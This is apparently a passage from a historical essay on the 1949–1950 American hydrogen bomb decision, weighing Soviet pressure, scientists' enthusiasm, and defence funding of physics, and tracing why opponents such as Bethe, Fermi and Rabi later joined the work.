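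Coffey's simpler version is that Truman had suffered months of bad news and "just needed to look tough". Bad news and Congress clearly mattered in January. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found that 73 per cent of Americans supported the decision and 18 per cent opposed it. But Truman kept the March order secret, so it could not have made him look tough to voters. By then the public had also grown more cautious, with 68 per cent wanting to seek international control before going ahead, compared with about half at the end of January. He may still have been thinking of the Joint Committee, which knew about the programme and would have noticed slow progress. But unlike a wish to look tough in public, a fear of falling behind the Soviet Union explains both orders.

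David Rosenberg, a historian of American nuclear strategy, looked to military planning for an explanation. In *American Atomic Strategy and the Hydrogen Bomb Decision* (1979), he stressed two pessimistic official studies of what an atomic air offensive against the Soviet Union would accomplish. If ordinary atomic bombs might not win a war, a much larger bomb would appeal to war planners. The dates of the studies somewhat weaken this account. One was finished in May 1949, months before the Soviet test, and did not lead to a hydrogen bomb programme. The other is dated 10 February 1950, ten days after the January order, although officials may have known its findings earlier. Rosenberg's evidence therefore seems to explain the March order better than the January one.

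In *The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide Without Actually Choosing* (1961), Warner Schilling, a political scientist at Columbia University, described the January order as a minimal choice that committed the government to as little as possible and kept its options open. The committee of three had itself asked whether a programme to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" about what to do after a successful test. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the general review of American strategy that Truman ordered on the same day as the work on the bomb, reproduces its question.

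Schilling's reading fits the wording of the January order better than its effects. The wording left options open, but people who wanted the bomb were already narrowing them. Foster later reminded his colleagues that Truman's January letter had also called for simultaneous work on the necessary ordnance and a carrier for the bomb, neither of which a purely scientific investigation would have required. Johnson had made sure that nothing in the recommendations reserved the decision on production, and Truman's March order came only 38 days after the January one. Acheson had recognised that production would probably follow soon after a successful test.

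Schilling also interviewed more than sixty people involved in the decision. Many years later, Ken Young, a British historian of public policy, completed the book based on those interviews, *Super Bomb*. Young and Schilling (2019) trace the conflict to the different interests of the AEC, Los Alamos, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House. They see it in many ways as a proxy battle over strategic bombing (attacks on an enemy's cities and industry) and the role of the US Strategic Air Command, which would carry it out. They argue that after Truman's order, opponents of the hydrogen bomb turned to promoting battlefield atomic weapons and air defence.

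This helps explain why the GAC both opposed the Super and recommended battlefield weapons. Conant feared that the hydrogen bomb would become an excuse to neglect American ground forces in Europe. Organisational interests predict individuals' views less well. The five AEC commissioners split three to two, though they belonged to the same organisation. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, sided with the GAC, while most of the laboratory's physicists wanted the bomb. The armed services had an obvious interest in a larger weapon, yet in November one of their officials admitted that analysts had not thought deeply about how to use it.

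### Removing the Soviet test, or the enthusiasts

If the Soviet Union had not tested a bomb in August 1949, Truman would almost certainly not have ordered work on the Super in January 1950. Between 1947 and August 1949 he had the same scientists, including Teller, and roughly the same design, but he did not order the work. Other events that autumn also alarmed Americans, especially the Communist victory in China. But the Joint Committee put an all-out hydrogen bomb effort on its agenda two days before Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic on 1 October, and Strauss's memorandum was about staying ahead of the Soviet Union.

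Without the Soviet test, the United States might still have built the hydrogen bomb later. In July 1949 Truman had asked Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal to review the atomic programme, and even before the Soviet test they had recommended speeding it up. Los Alamos was also planning to test a booster in 1951. The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 might have led to an order for the hydrogen bomb even if the Soviet Union had had no atomic weapon. So the Soviet test certainly explains the date of Truman's order, but perhaps not why the bomb was eventually built.

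The effect of scientists' enthusiasm is harder to judge. Suppose Teller, Lawrence and Alvarez had stayed at home in October 1949, but physicists had known just as much about the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Committee already had the Super on its list, and Strauss had written his memorandum before Lawrence and Alvarez reached Washington. The Joint Chiefs would still have thought a Soviet monopoly intolerable, and the GAC would still have thought the weapon probably feasible. Truman might have heard about the weapon less often and less urgently, and might have decided some months later, but it is difficult to see why he would have decided differently.

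If every scientist had instead told Truman that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, he would have had no reason to fear a Soviet one. But that would have been a change in their technical judgement, not just in their enthusiasm. A physicist can think a weapon is possible and still hate the idea of it, as Fermi and Rabi did.

Scientists' opposition mattered less than one might expect. According to Galison and Bernstein, most of the well-known scientists who spoke publicly opposed the bomb, although Harold Urey, the discoverer of deuterium, and the physicist Arthur Compton supported it. That count leaves out Truman's own advisers, whom he had silenced, but most of them opposed the bomb too. If the most eminent scientists had made the decision, they would probably have rejected the bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos mostly wanted it, as did a good number at Berkeley, Chicago and Princeton, but their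 view won because Truman, Acheson and the Joint Chiefs shared it.

### The options that reached Truman

People who emphasise technical fascination can accept nearly all of this and still object that Truman could approve the bomb only because physicists had kept the idea alive. In York's account, most of the proposed responses to the Soviet test were more or better versions of what the United States already had, and only the Super was radically different. If nobody had worked on it, frightened officials would have had to choose from the other proposals. Bundy, who thought politics important, also wrote that the first pressure for the bomb came from "scientific enthusiasts and their political supporters".

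Bundy himself provides the best support for this objection. Truman was given two options, to build the bomb as fast as possible or to renounce it unilaterally, and Bundy thought he chose correctly. York had shown that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up in time. Bundy accepted this as a technical matter, but he did not think any president could have survived the political damage of waiting.

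Bundy argued that Truman never saw a third option, an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither side would test a thermonuclear weapon. It would have needed no inspectors on Soviet territory, because American aircraft could detect a large test from outside, as they had detected the Soviet atomic test. Neither country could be confident of having a hydrogen bomb without testing it. Fermi and Rabi had come close to this proposal in their minority statement to the GAC, but nobody asked them to develop it, and the officials working for the committee of three never studied it. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed.

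Teller, Lawrence and Alvarez travelled, wrote letters and talked to senators, and their proposal reached the President. Fermi and Rabi put theirs in writing but did not lobby for it, and Rabi later regretted that the GAC had left the lobbying to the other side. Enthusiasm can affect a president's decision even if he does not share it, because the people who care most about a proposal do the most to put it before him.

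But the scientists did not control which proposals Truman considered. He chose the three advisers, imposed the secrecy and wanted an answer before the public could debate the question. His naval aide had suggested that Oppenheimer, Conant and the diplomat George Kennan, who opposed the bomb, might help the committee, but the committee relied on less independent officials. Enthusiasts had also recommended other weapons without getting a presidential order. Before October 1949 Lawrence had been urging a larger programme in radiological warfare, the use of radioactive material against troops or civilians. He had the same prestige then and many of the same contacts, but the Soviet Union had not yet tested an atomic bomb, and Truman issued no comparable order.

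## The case that money and laboratories steered physicists

Truman could order work on the hydrogen bomb, but the physicists had to come from universities and laboratories that already relied heavily on defence money. Some historians think this dependence explains more of physicists' behaviour than fascination does. If defence agencies pay for a physicist's equipment, students and colleagues, he needs no extra incentive to work on defence problems. In time he may also come to find them the most interesting in his field.

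Funding explains the large weapons programme from 1951 onward much better than it explains the decision to start one. It also makes fascination and incentives harder to compare, because money can influence what physicists find fascinating.

### A discipline that needed the money

Dissent's *Arms and the Man*, a Cold War magazine essay, argues that scientists "are not bribed to work on weapons research", but that their laboratories had come to depend on defence funds. Military agencies subsidised most jobs in science, directly or indirectly. Many scientists who refused military work would therefore have to leave science, and would also lose the respect of their colleagues.

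The dependence on military money began with the war, when universities used it to expand their science departments. They expected to shrink the departments afterwards. According to a history excerpted by the Los Alamos Study Group, representatives of the Navy and the War Department then told university presidents that the funding would continue, that nobody would have to be dismissed, and that physicists could work on theory without producing anything of immediate military use.

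In October 1946, Philip Morrison, who had tried that spring to slow down the Super's enthusiasts, reported that the armed services had paid for some or all of the research in half the papers at a recent meeting of the American Physical Society. He said some schools got 90 per cent of their research money from the Navy. Morrison feared that the services would eventually want weapons in return, and that war would have bought science "on the installment plan". But he also said that physicists needed the money, because the field now required reactors and accelerators that no university could afford.

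General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, thought scientists returned to government research for another reason. He said they grew restless after about six months of freedom, and almost all of them came back "because it was just too exciting". According to the history that quotes him, most would otherwise have had to change their profession. Groves and Morrison may both have been right, because the physics that excited many of these people needed large machines that only the government could pay for.

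### Forman's argument and Kevles's reply

The historian Paul Forman made the most influential version of this argument in his 1987 article *Behind quantum electronics*. David Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, summarises its figures in a lecture. American funding for basic physics, meaning research with no particular device in view, grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting just before the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96 per cent of the money for academic physics research in 1949. By 1954 their share was 98 per cent, even though the government had created a civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

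These figures count the AEC as a defence agency. That is reasonable, since it ran the nuclear weapons programme, but it also paid for accelerators with no obvious military use. The percentages are therefore a much more direct measure of who paid for physics than of how far the research served military purposes.

Forman argued that the money had redirected American physics while physicists believed they were following their own curiosity. Wang, in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, quotes his view that they had only "the illusion of autonomy". Forman's main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser and its microwave forerunner, the maser. According to a history of the laser in Physics Today, the Navy's research office asked the physicist Charles Townes to organise a conference on the subject for 1959. The office's scientists thought the new techniques were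 revolutionising microwave technology, which the armed services used in radar. Townes could enjoy the science and do it well while his field grew in a direction that suited the Navy.

The historian Daniel Kevles replied to Forman three years later in *Cold war and hot physics*. He agrees that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957. But he points out that physics flourished and, in his account, diversified under them, including particle physics as well as the branches of electronics that the armed services needed. Physicists also influenced their patrons, because they advised the government on weapons and gained access to the White House. Kevles thinks they kept real control of their agenda and, according to Wang, that most of them welcomed the arrangement, especially after the Korean War began.

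Some physicists at the time certainly knew how much of their work was military. Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote in "Physics, physicists, and security", published in *Physics Today*, that for fifteen years a high proportion of American physicists' working hours had been related to national security. Physicists can hardly have been mistaken about who was paying, so any illusion they had was probably about who had chosen the direction of their basic research.

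### What would separate the two

Both historians accept that defence agencies paid for most of the research, so more budget figures will not settle their disagreement. More useful evidence would be what physicists wanted to study before the money arrived, which proposals the agencies rejected, and what physicists did when funding fell. If Forman is right, physicists' interests should have shifted towards whatever the armed services needed. Kevles's view implies instead that physicists often got money for problems with no military use, and kept working on the same questions when their funder changed.

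Particle physics fits Kevles's account better. In 1957 Stanford physicists asked the government for $78 million to build a two-mile accelerator. Wang found that their proposal justified the expense almost entirely by the machine's value to particle physics. The AEC had to present such machines to Congress as part of the competition with the Soviet Union, but the physicists had chosen this one for their own reasons. They privately preferred Navy money to the AEC's because the Navy tended to leave universities more autonomy.

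From 1948, a private foundation supported research at the University of Michigan on peaceful uses of nuclear physics. According to Physics Today's *Cold War science*, this money helped Donald Glaser invent the bubble chamber, which makes particle tracks visible. Glaser worked on much the same physics as people at laboratories funded by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Physicists would probably have wanted to study particles whoever paid, but fewer could have done so without the AEC's money.

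Oceanography fits Forman's argument better. Naomi Oreskes found in *Science on a Mission*, her history of the subject, that Navy funding did affect the content of American research on the ocean, according to a review by Watkins and Ohnesorge. The evidence from 1953 is more ambiguous. When President Dwight Eisenhower cut military research spending that year, universities scaled down their programmes, and Boston University closed its optics laboratory. Optica, the professional society for optics, records that veterans of the laboratory became the core of Itek, a company founded in 1957 with Rockefeller family money. Their interest in optics outlasted the cut, but they still needed outside funding to pursue it.

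Kaiser finds Forman's argument too one-dimensional, and he tested rival causes in a case of his own. American courses in quantum mechanics often discussed the theory's philosophical puzzles in the 1930s but mostly stopped after the war. Departments that dropped philosophy sent their students to the same kinds of jobs as departments that kept it, which is evidence against employers' demands as the cause. Class size was a much better predictor of whether a course covered philosophy. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020) shows that courses with a good deal of philosophical material in the mid-1950s had about 13 students on average, compared with about 39 in courses with little. Government money still mattered because it helped to fill the classrooms, but teachers could drop philosophy without any official disapproving of it.

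In *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, Heyck and Kaiser (2010) likewise caution that the source and scale of funding did not determine what researchers found. In one military-funded project, scholars who interviewed Soviet refugees concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe.

Kevles is probably right about how free most individual physicists were, and Forman about the size and balance of the discipline. A physicist could choose freely among the available jobs while defence agencies decided how many jobs each field had. Neither point shows that any particular physicist worked on the hydrogen bomb because of money.

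### Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley

Ernest Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley is the best place to look for institutional self-interest in the 1949 debate. Its large accelerators depended on money from the AEC, which had already shown that it would spend to keep physicists happy. In 1948 the GAC advised that science required only one new accelerator of the most powerful kind. According to Kaiser, the AEC built two, including one at Berkeley, because it did not want to hurt physicists' morale.

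Lawrence and Alvarez campaigned for the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, but they also had a project of their own, a heavy-water reactor that would supply neutrons to make the tritium the bomb seemed to need. Galison and Bernstein report that Lawrence discussed both the reactor and the bomb with William Knowland, a Republican senator on the Joint Committee who could help secure funding. Rabi, who would soon sign a statement against the bomb, was happy with the reactor plan. He told the two men that they had been playing with their cyclotron for four years and it was time they got back to work.

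Robert Serber, by then the leading theorist at Berkeley, told the GAC that the reactor was needed. He already believed the design for the Super would never work and was glad not to have to discuss it. At least some of the support at Berkeley was therefore for a large new machine, whatever happened to the bomb.

The laboratory's interests do not explain the timing, though. Lawrence had wanted large machines and AEC money before the Soviet test, but he took up the hydrogen bomb only after it. His experience running a big laboratory probably influenced what he then proposed. If Berkeley had held no AEC contracts, he might have gone to Washington without a reactor plan, but he would still have had reason to worry about the Soviet test.

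Dependence on the AEC could also make Lawrence cautious. In 1954 the AEC's lawyers expected him to give damaging evidence against Oppenheimer, but he never testified. He was ill, and Galison and Bernstein write that he also feared offending Oppenheimer's supporters and endangering his laboratory's AEC funding.

### Project Matterhorn

In 1951 the theorist John Wheeler set up Project Matterhorn at Princeton with money from the Atomic Energy Commission. Its weapons group calculated how the fuel of a hydrogen bomb would burn, while a separate group under the astronomer Lyman Spitzer studied controlled fusion as a source of power. Wheeler promoted the project partly as a way to train graduate students, and young physicists did much of the work.

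That was a good argument to make to the AEC, which worried about the supply of physicists. Kaiser notes that in 1950 Henry Smyth, an AEC commissioner and former head of Princeton's physics department, called scientific manpower a "war commodity", to be stockpiled and rationed. Training students was also an effective way to recruit them. In 1953, three-quarters of the physicists who finished doctorates with AEC support took jobs with the AEC.

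A student could thus begin weapons work without deciding to become a weapons designer. He had a well-known supervisor, a hard problem and a salary, and afterwards he had skills that the AEC wanted. Funding is most persuasive as an explanation of why people gradually joined the work and stayed. It is less persuasive for Wheeler, who had gone to Los Alamos to work on the bomb in 1950, before Matterhorn existed. Rabi also consulted for the project, although he had opposed the bomb in 1949.

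### The campaign for a second laboratory

Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly, and in 1951 he began campaigning for a second weapons laboratory. The Air Force and the Joint Committee supported him, and the GAC opposed him. According to Galison and Bernstein, critics thought a second laboratory would get in the way of Los Alamos, while supporters thought it was a necessary investment in hydrogen bombs. The argument about weapons was therefore also about how the AEC should divide its resources.

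The AEC gave way in 1952, and the new laboratory opened that September at Livermore, California. Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory ran it, on a former naval air station it was already using. Berkeley gained a great deal from the decision. But Los Alamos, the only existing weapons laboratory, had good reason to oppose a competitor, and the campaign had begun with Teller's impatience. A scientist's commitment to a weapon helped create an institution, which then had its own staff and budget to protect.

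Livermore had almost nothing to do with the first hydrogen bomb, because it opened only two months before the test of November 1952. When two journalists gave Livermore much of the credit in a 1954 book, Fermi replied publicly that perhaps 95 per cent of the development had taken place at Los Alamos. Norris Bradbury went further and said that Los Alamos had developed every successful thermonuclear weapon that existed. The dates support him, although he was defending his own laboratory.

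The new laboratory mattered more afterwards, when two groups were competing to design warheads and each needed new ideas to justify its budget. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *Science and War*, raise the disturbing possibility that Cold War scientists proposed weapons to get research funds. This is plausible at a laboratory with hundreds of salaries to pay. It is hard to prove, because a laboratory can usually find someone who sincerely believes in the next weapon, and proof would require something like a designer who proposed a weapon he thought unnecessary.

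### Weak laboratories in 1949

Funding explains the original decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb much less well. Galison and Bernstein contrast the 1949 debate with disputes over military aircraft, in which manufacturers stood to win or lose large contracts. No company had a comparable interest in the hydrogen bomb, and Los Alamos had less influence than the GAC. Bradbury and his colleagues generally favoured the weapon, but they worried about what it would take from their other work.

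After the war, Los Alamos's incentives favoured atomic bombs over the hydrogen bomb. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a study of the laboratory in that period, describes how it had lost most of its scientists and its sense of purpose. To secure its future, it had to make weapons that the armed forces would want and existing aircraft could carry. Calculations for the 1948 atomic tests took up all the time on its punched-card machines, so none was left for the hydrogen bomb. Bradbury improved atomic bombs and kept the hydrogen bomb as a sideline, which is roughly what a director who thought only about his budget would have done.

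General dependence on defence money cannot explain why physicists disagreed about the bomb. By Forman's figures, defence agencies paid for 96 per cent of academic physics research in 1949, which would include the work of the bomb's opponents as well as its supporters. Rabi's colleagues at Columbia needed government money much as Lawrence's did at Berkeley. A more specific interest, such as the Berkeley reactor, might explain the disagreement, but only a few people had one.

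Truman would very probably have made the same decision in January 1950 without the AEC's contracts at Berkeley. But his order would have achieved little, however interesting the physics was, if the AEC had not had the money to hire staff, pay for calculations and run tests in the Pacific.

### How money changes what people find interesting

Victor Weisskopf, whose long talk with Bethe in 1949 helped keep Bethe off the hydrogen bomb, had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos during the war. He joined out of patriotism and fear of a German bomb, and at first he secretly hoped that the technical difficulties would prove insurmountable. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, quotes his memoir, which says that as the daily work absorbed him and his colleagues, "any misgivings that we had at the start began to fade". After Germany surrendered, he did not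 even think of leaving.

In the summer of 1945, Weisskopf could have truthfully said that he was still at the laboratory because he was attached to the problem. But that attachment had grown while he worked there, and the government had built the laboratory and supplied his colleagues and his goal. Technical fascination was a real cause of his staying, and the institution had helped to produce it. He wrote about this more than forty years later and found the memory somewhat depressing, so he had no obvious reason to invent it.

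Universities could have a similar effect on whole groups of students. In the mid-1950s the Berkeley physics department declined to promote Roland Good, who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory. Kaiser found that Good's colleagues considered him a productive researcher but complained that his subject did not provide enough thesis topics for their very large number of students. After such decisions, fewer students would encounter these questions and have a chance to become fascinated by them.

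Sometimes interest and reward are too closely combined to separate. By 1964 more than 500 research groups were studying the laser. According to another history in Physics Today, the laser offered military contractors both an exciting technical challenge and the promise of profits. A physicist at one of these companies might not have known whether the challenge or the profits had brought him there.

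This limits what the counterfactual test can show. A physicist who lost his funding for a month would have kept the same interests, so it makes sense to ask whether he would have carried on without the money. But if the funding had never existed, he might have trained in another field and become fascinated by something else. The counterfactual test therefore works fairly well for the few months between the Soviet atomic test and Truman's order, and much less well for a whole career.

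Incentives did not create every physicist's fascination, however. Teller worked on the Super during the war even though this went against his laboratory's priorities. The students who came to Matterhorn in 1951 are harder to judge, because they were already being paid to work on the hydrogen bomb when they first encountered the problem.

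## Why opponents of the hydrogen bomb later worked on it

Money helps to explain why students drifted into weapons work, but it explains much less about why Hans Bethe, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi worked on the hydrogen bomb after opposing it in the autumn of 1949. All three were already established professors with great prestige.

Three events that may have led opponents to work on the hydrogen bomb happened one at a time. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, the Korean War began in June, and Teller and Ulam found their new design in the spring of 1951. This sequence is the closest thing to an experiment in the history of the bomb, because historians can see who changed his mind after each event. But the war was still going on when the design appeared, so nobody can tell what effect the design would have had in peacetime.

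Few, if any, of the opponents changed their minds because of Truman's 1950 order to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. Some became consultants because of the Korean War, including Bethe, who had doubts about the project but became a full participant because of the Teller-Ulam design. He explained his reasons in more detail than the others did. The design seems to have mattered to him mainly because it showed that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and probably much less because it was elegant.

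### Recruiting after Truman's order

In March 1950 Teller published an appeal to physicists called "Back to the laboratories". He wrote that they had been "on a honeymoon with mesons", the short-lived particles many of them were then studying, and told them that the holiday was over. In effect, he was complaining that technical fascination with other research was keeping some physicists away from the bomb.

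Los Alamos badly needed theorists. Fitzpatrick (1998), in *Igniting the Light Elements*, a history of the laboratory's hydrogen bomb project, found that its theoretical division shrank from 35 senior staff in 1945 to eight in 1946 and had recovered to 22 by the end of 1949. After Truman's order, the laboratory lengthened its working week from 40 to 48 hours and expected to hire 400 people within a year. Teller was unimpressed because most of the scientists among the recruits were new PhDs and few were theoretical physicists. He thought a dozen good people could be worth as much as the rest of the recruits.

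He toured American universities that winter and spring, and said he was shocked by the "icyness" of his younger colleagues. They did not want to deal with secrecy, security clearances, loyalty checks, the FBI or politicians. Some also had moral objections to the bomb. Most of these reasons were institutional incentives against joining.

Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, also struggled to recruit physicists because universities were reluctant to release their best. He wanted encouragement for Wheeler and Teller from as high as the President, and he thought that members of the GAC had no right to stay neutral about a programme they advised on. According to Galison and Bernstein, he wanted Oppenheimer to help recruit young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He believed that Julian Schwinger, a leading theorist at Harvard, would refuse as things stood but might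 come if James Conant, Harvard's president, suggested he consider it. Teller told Senator McMahon's chief aide that a man like Conant or Oppenheimer could informally do much to help or hurt recruitment.

Both men thought that physicists cared about the opinion of respected colleagues, an incentive that a salary could not easily replace. They may have exaggerated it, since failing recruiters have a reason to blame someone else. But others at the laboratory also noticed that money and an order were not enough. When a congressional aide asked Bradbury about staffing in May 1950, he replied that he could use "a Bethe or two, but they don't come by the dozen".

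John Manley, the associate director who had sided with the GAC, told the same aide that many good people found weapons of mass destruction morally repugnant and would work on them only if convinced that national defence required it. "Then they will do it," the aide reported him as saying. The Korean War began about six weeks later.

The order had some effect. *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (Bethe, 1982), an essay written in 1954 and kept secret for about 25 years, gives figures from Bradbury showing that the theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950. Teller and Wheeler claimed that summer that the number of theorists had fallen, but they were asking the AEC for more recruits, and some of the new staff had probably not arrived yet. When Bethe visited Los Alamos around 1 April 1950 and tried to defend the GAC's advice against the bomb, he met "almost universal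 hostility" from people at the laboratory, which was working on the bomb at high speed.

Within a few months of the order, Los Alamos had an enthusiastic staff and was hiring more young scientists, even though it had no workable design. The prominent opponents were still staying away.

### Wheeler and Ulam

John Wheeler, who later set up Project Matterhorn at Princeton, was one well-known theorist who did come. He had not opposed the bomb. He was on a fellowship in Paris when the AEC asked him to join, and he recalled it telling him that everyone else it had tried was "immovable". He said he was torn. Over breakfast in Copenhagen, the physicist Niels Bohr asked whether he imagined Europe would be free of Soviet control without the American atomic bomb. Bohr did not advise him either way, but after an agonizing discussion with his wife, Wheeler gave up his work in Paris and arrived at Los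 Alamos in March 1950.

Physics Today's *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* says that Wheeler volunteered quickly, so he may have remembered more hesitation than he showed. It also says that in early 1950 nobody had a good idea of how to make a hydrogen bomb work, so an elegant design cannot have attracted him. He might have hoped to enjoy looking for one, but he said that he had not wanted to go and went because of Soviet power in Europe.

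Stanislaw Ulam had been back at Los Alamos since 1946, so his choice was whether to continue. In his memoirs he wrote that nobody should start a project that might lead to horrible ends. But once the possibility existed, he thought it better to find out whether it was real. He also felt such matters were safer with scientists than with demagogues or with politicians who did not understand them. He added that the Soviet Union would build the bomb anyway, that it was not essentially different from a large number of atomic bombs, and that it might make war less likely.

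Ulam wanted to know the answer for the old design as well as the new one, a motive close to technical fascination. His other reasons did not depend on finding the calculations interesting.

### Wheeler's letter to Feynman

By the end of 1950 Wheeler had decided to move part of the work to Princeton, because too few theorists would come to New Mexico. He gave Ernest Lawrence this reason for the move.

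Wheeler particularly wanted Richard Feynman, his former student, who had done brilliant work at Los Alamos during the war and was planning to spend a year in Brazil. On 29 March 1951 Wheeler wrote to him that there was at least a 40 per cent chance of war by September. He asked Feynman to consider working on the hydrogen bomb at Princeton until at least September 1952.

The letter also appealed to Feynman's interests and his sense of his own usefulness. Wheeler mocked what he called the "hair-shirt philosophy" of many nuclear physicists, who in his view thought nuclear physics was too interesting to work on in wartime and advised generals on tactics instead. He argued that such advice might double the effect of existing weapons, while better weapons could multiply it by five or twenty. He told Feynman that Princeton would be an "idea factory" where he would make more difference than anywhere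 else in the country, but Feynman declined.

The threat of war and the promise of interesting work together were not enough to recruit him. Wheeler's joke about hair shirts also suggests that interest could deter scientists. If he was right about his colleagues, some of them felt that enjoying a subject was a reason to avoid it in wartime.

But Feynman's refusal is weak evidence of how attractive the new design was. Wheeler wrote to him 20 days after Teller and Ulam's first report and six days before Teller had the complete design on paper. Even if Wheeler already knew about the idea, he could hardly have explained it in a recruiting letter, because it was secret.

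Secrecy limits what the elegance of the design can explain. That elegance could encourage consultants to do more and staff to work harder, but it could not draw in physicists who were not cleared to hear about the design. Manley had made a related point in May 1950, when he said that good people would avoid the project as long as secrecy kept them ignorant of its progress. Moving the work to Princeton did not solve the recruiting problem either, according to Galison and Bernstein.

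### Bethe's changes of position

Bethe is the best test of the rival explanations because he said what might change his mind before he changed it. Galison and Bernstein found no sign that he opposed the hydrogen bomb during the war or the early Cold War, and in 1949 he took out a patent on the device. After the Soviet atomic test, Oppenheimer reported that Bethe was seriously thinking of returning to Los Alamos full time, but Bethe then talked to Victor Weisskopf and refused to go.

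On 12 February 1950, Bethe said on a television programme with Oppenheimer and Albert Einstein that the only reason to develop hydrogen bombs was that the Soviet Union might get them first and use them to force an American surrender. Two days later he wrote to Bradbury that developing the weapon was morally wrong and bad for national security, and that he would take no part in discussions about it, though he might reconsider if war broke out. More than a year before the new design, he had therefore named two things that could justify the work, both unrelated to the quality of the physics.

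In March Lewis Strauss planned to show Bethe parts of Klaus Fuchs's confession, expecting that this would "straighten Bethe out" and impress other physicists too. The Fuchs case did not change Bethe's position, which is a little surprising if fear of the Soviet Union was enough to move him. But he was not convinced that anyone could build the bomb, according to a biography by Los Alamos National Laboratory. If no one could, stolen plans for it posed little threat.

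The Korean War changed Bethe's position. He began consulting on the project in the summer of 1950, although he still hoped it would fail. The Los Alamos biography quotes him saying that his "chief desire was to clinch the argument that the H-bomb would not work". He explained in his essay that a convincing proof of this would have applied to the Soviet Union as well, and would have made both countries safer than they could ever be once the bomb existed.

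This was a reasonable hope at the time, because Ulam and Fermi were finding that summer that the old design probably would not work. It also sounds convenient, since it let Bethe work on a fascinating problem while still opposing the weapon, and some people would call it a rationalization. But he had refused the same problem a few months before the war, when it was just as interesting.

Hans Bethe hoped the hydrogen bomb would prove impossible until the spring of 1951, when a new design made that hope untenable. He then worked on the bomb in earnest. *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005), an article by two physicists who knew him well, says that he led a theoretical group at Los Alamos and spent more than a year there between 1951 and 1953. He still called the hydrogen bomb a calamity in 1954. He worked on it because he believed that a country in an arms race had to try to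 win, although it could also try to stop the race from starting.

At Oppenheimer's hearing that year, a lawyer asked Bethe whether his attitude in 1949 would have been different if the new idea had already been available, which is almost exactly the counterfactual test. Bethe said this was very difficult to answer, but that he believed it might have been. He clearly admired the design, which he had just described as a stroke of genius and the kind of discovery that nobody can plan. But when the lawyer asked why his attitude might have been different, he talked about whether the bomb could be built. If it could, he felt that the United States should have it first and as soon as possible.

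Bethe's 1954 testimony needs some caution because he was defending a friend, and it was much safer at the time to say that he had wanted to beat the Soviet Union than that he had been unable to resist an appealing idea. His statements of February 1950 are better evidence, since he made them while he was refusing to work on the bomb.

He had acted similarly during the Second World War. Garwin and Gottfried report that he resisted joining the atomic bomb project for months because he thought nobody could obtain enough weapons-grade uranium in time to affect the war. He changed his mind after seeing Fermi's progress towards a chain reaction. The physics of fission was presumably interesting throughout, so the difference was that a bomb now looked practicable in time to be used in the war.

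Feasibility does not fully explain why Bethe later worked on the bomb. A working design did not answer the moral objection that had kept him off the project in 1949, and if anything made it more urgent. Bethe seems to have felt this, because he later said that his path had seemed logical but that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

The encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans* quotes Bethe giving another reason, that if he did not work on the bomb, somebody else would. Ulam similarly thought it conceited for a scientist to assume that a weapon could not be built without him. Bradbury's remark about wanting another one or two of Bethe suggests that he was hard to replace, so this argument is weaker for him than for an ordinary physicist. In 1950 the recruiters had looked for somebody else of his ability and mostly failed. By 1952 the argument was more plausible, because the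 laboratory had a larger staff and a design to work on.

### Fermi and Rabi

Galison and Bernstein do not quote Fermi or Rabi on why they came to work on the bomb, but the two men's statements at the GAC meeting of October 1949 give some indication. According to David Lilienthal's diary, Fermi thought that "one must explore it and do it", and that this left open whether anyone should use the weapon. The next day he and Rabi signed their statement calling the weapon evil. Galison and Bernstein think Fermi believed that the United States should try to prevent the bomb, but would reluctantly have to develop it if the Soviet Union did.

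Fermi could therefore investigate the bomb without approving of it. He was working on it with Ulam by the summer of 1950, after Truman's order. The order, the war or curiosity could each have brought him to Los Alamos, and the dates are too close together to show which did. The elegance of the new design cannot have drawn him there, because the design did not yet exist. That autumn, when Teller suggested that better data might rescue the Super, Fermi replied that the data would probably confirm how bad its prospects were.

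Rabi told the same meeting that the government would decide to go ahead, and that the only question was who would be willing to join. He later consulted for Matterhorn himself. That project was only getting under way in the spring of 1951, so the timing of his work fits the new design better than the order or the outbreak of war. In August 1953, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb that used some fusion, he warned Strauss in a letter that the Soviets might be progressing faster than the United States. He might not have felt the same way two years earlier, though, so the letter is weak evidence about why he joined.

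### Galison and Bernstein's five periods

Galison and Bernstein divide the hydrogen bomb debate into five periods. Most of the changes of position come at the boundaries between periods, which makes the debate look less erratic.

| Period | What began it | Where leading physicists stood |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 to August 1945 | The planning meeting at Berkeley | In favour, with no moral distinction between atomic and hydrogen bombs |
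| August 1945 to early 1947 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Mostly against, with Teller the main exception |
| Early 1947 to August 1949 | The failure of an American plan for international control of atomic energy | Modest support for a small programme |
| August 1949 to mid-1950 | The Soviet atomic test | Bitterly divided |
| From mid-1950 | The Korean War | Agreed, at least on the surface, that the work should go on |

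Galison and Bernstein use these periods to argue that scientists were not split into two fixed camps, one led by Teller and Lawrence and the other by Oppenheimer and Conant. They think historians too readily accepted that familiar story from the 1954 hearing. Lawrence had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1945, and Oppenheimer had supported it during the war. Scientists like these were reacting to the same events, often at about the same time.

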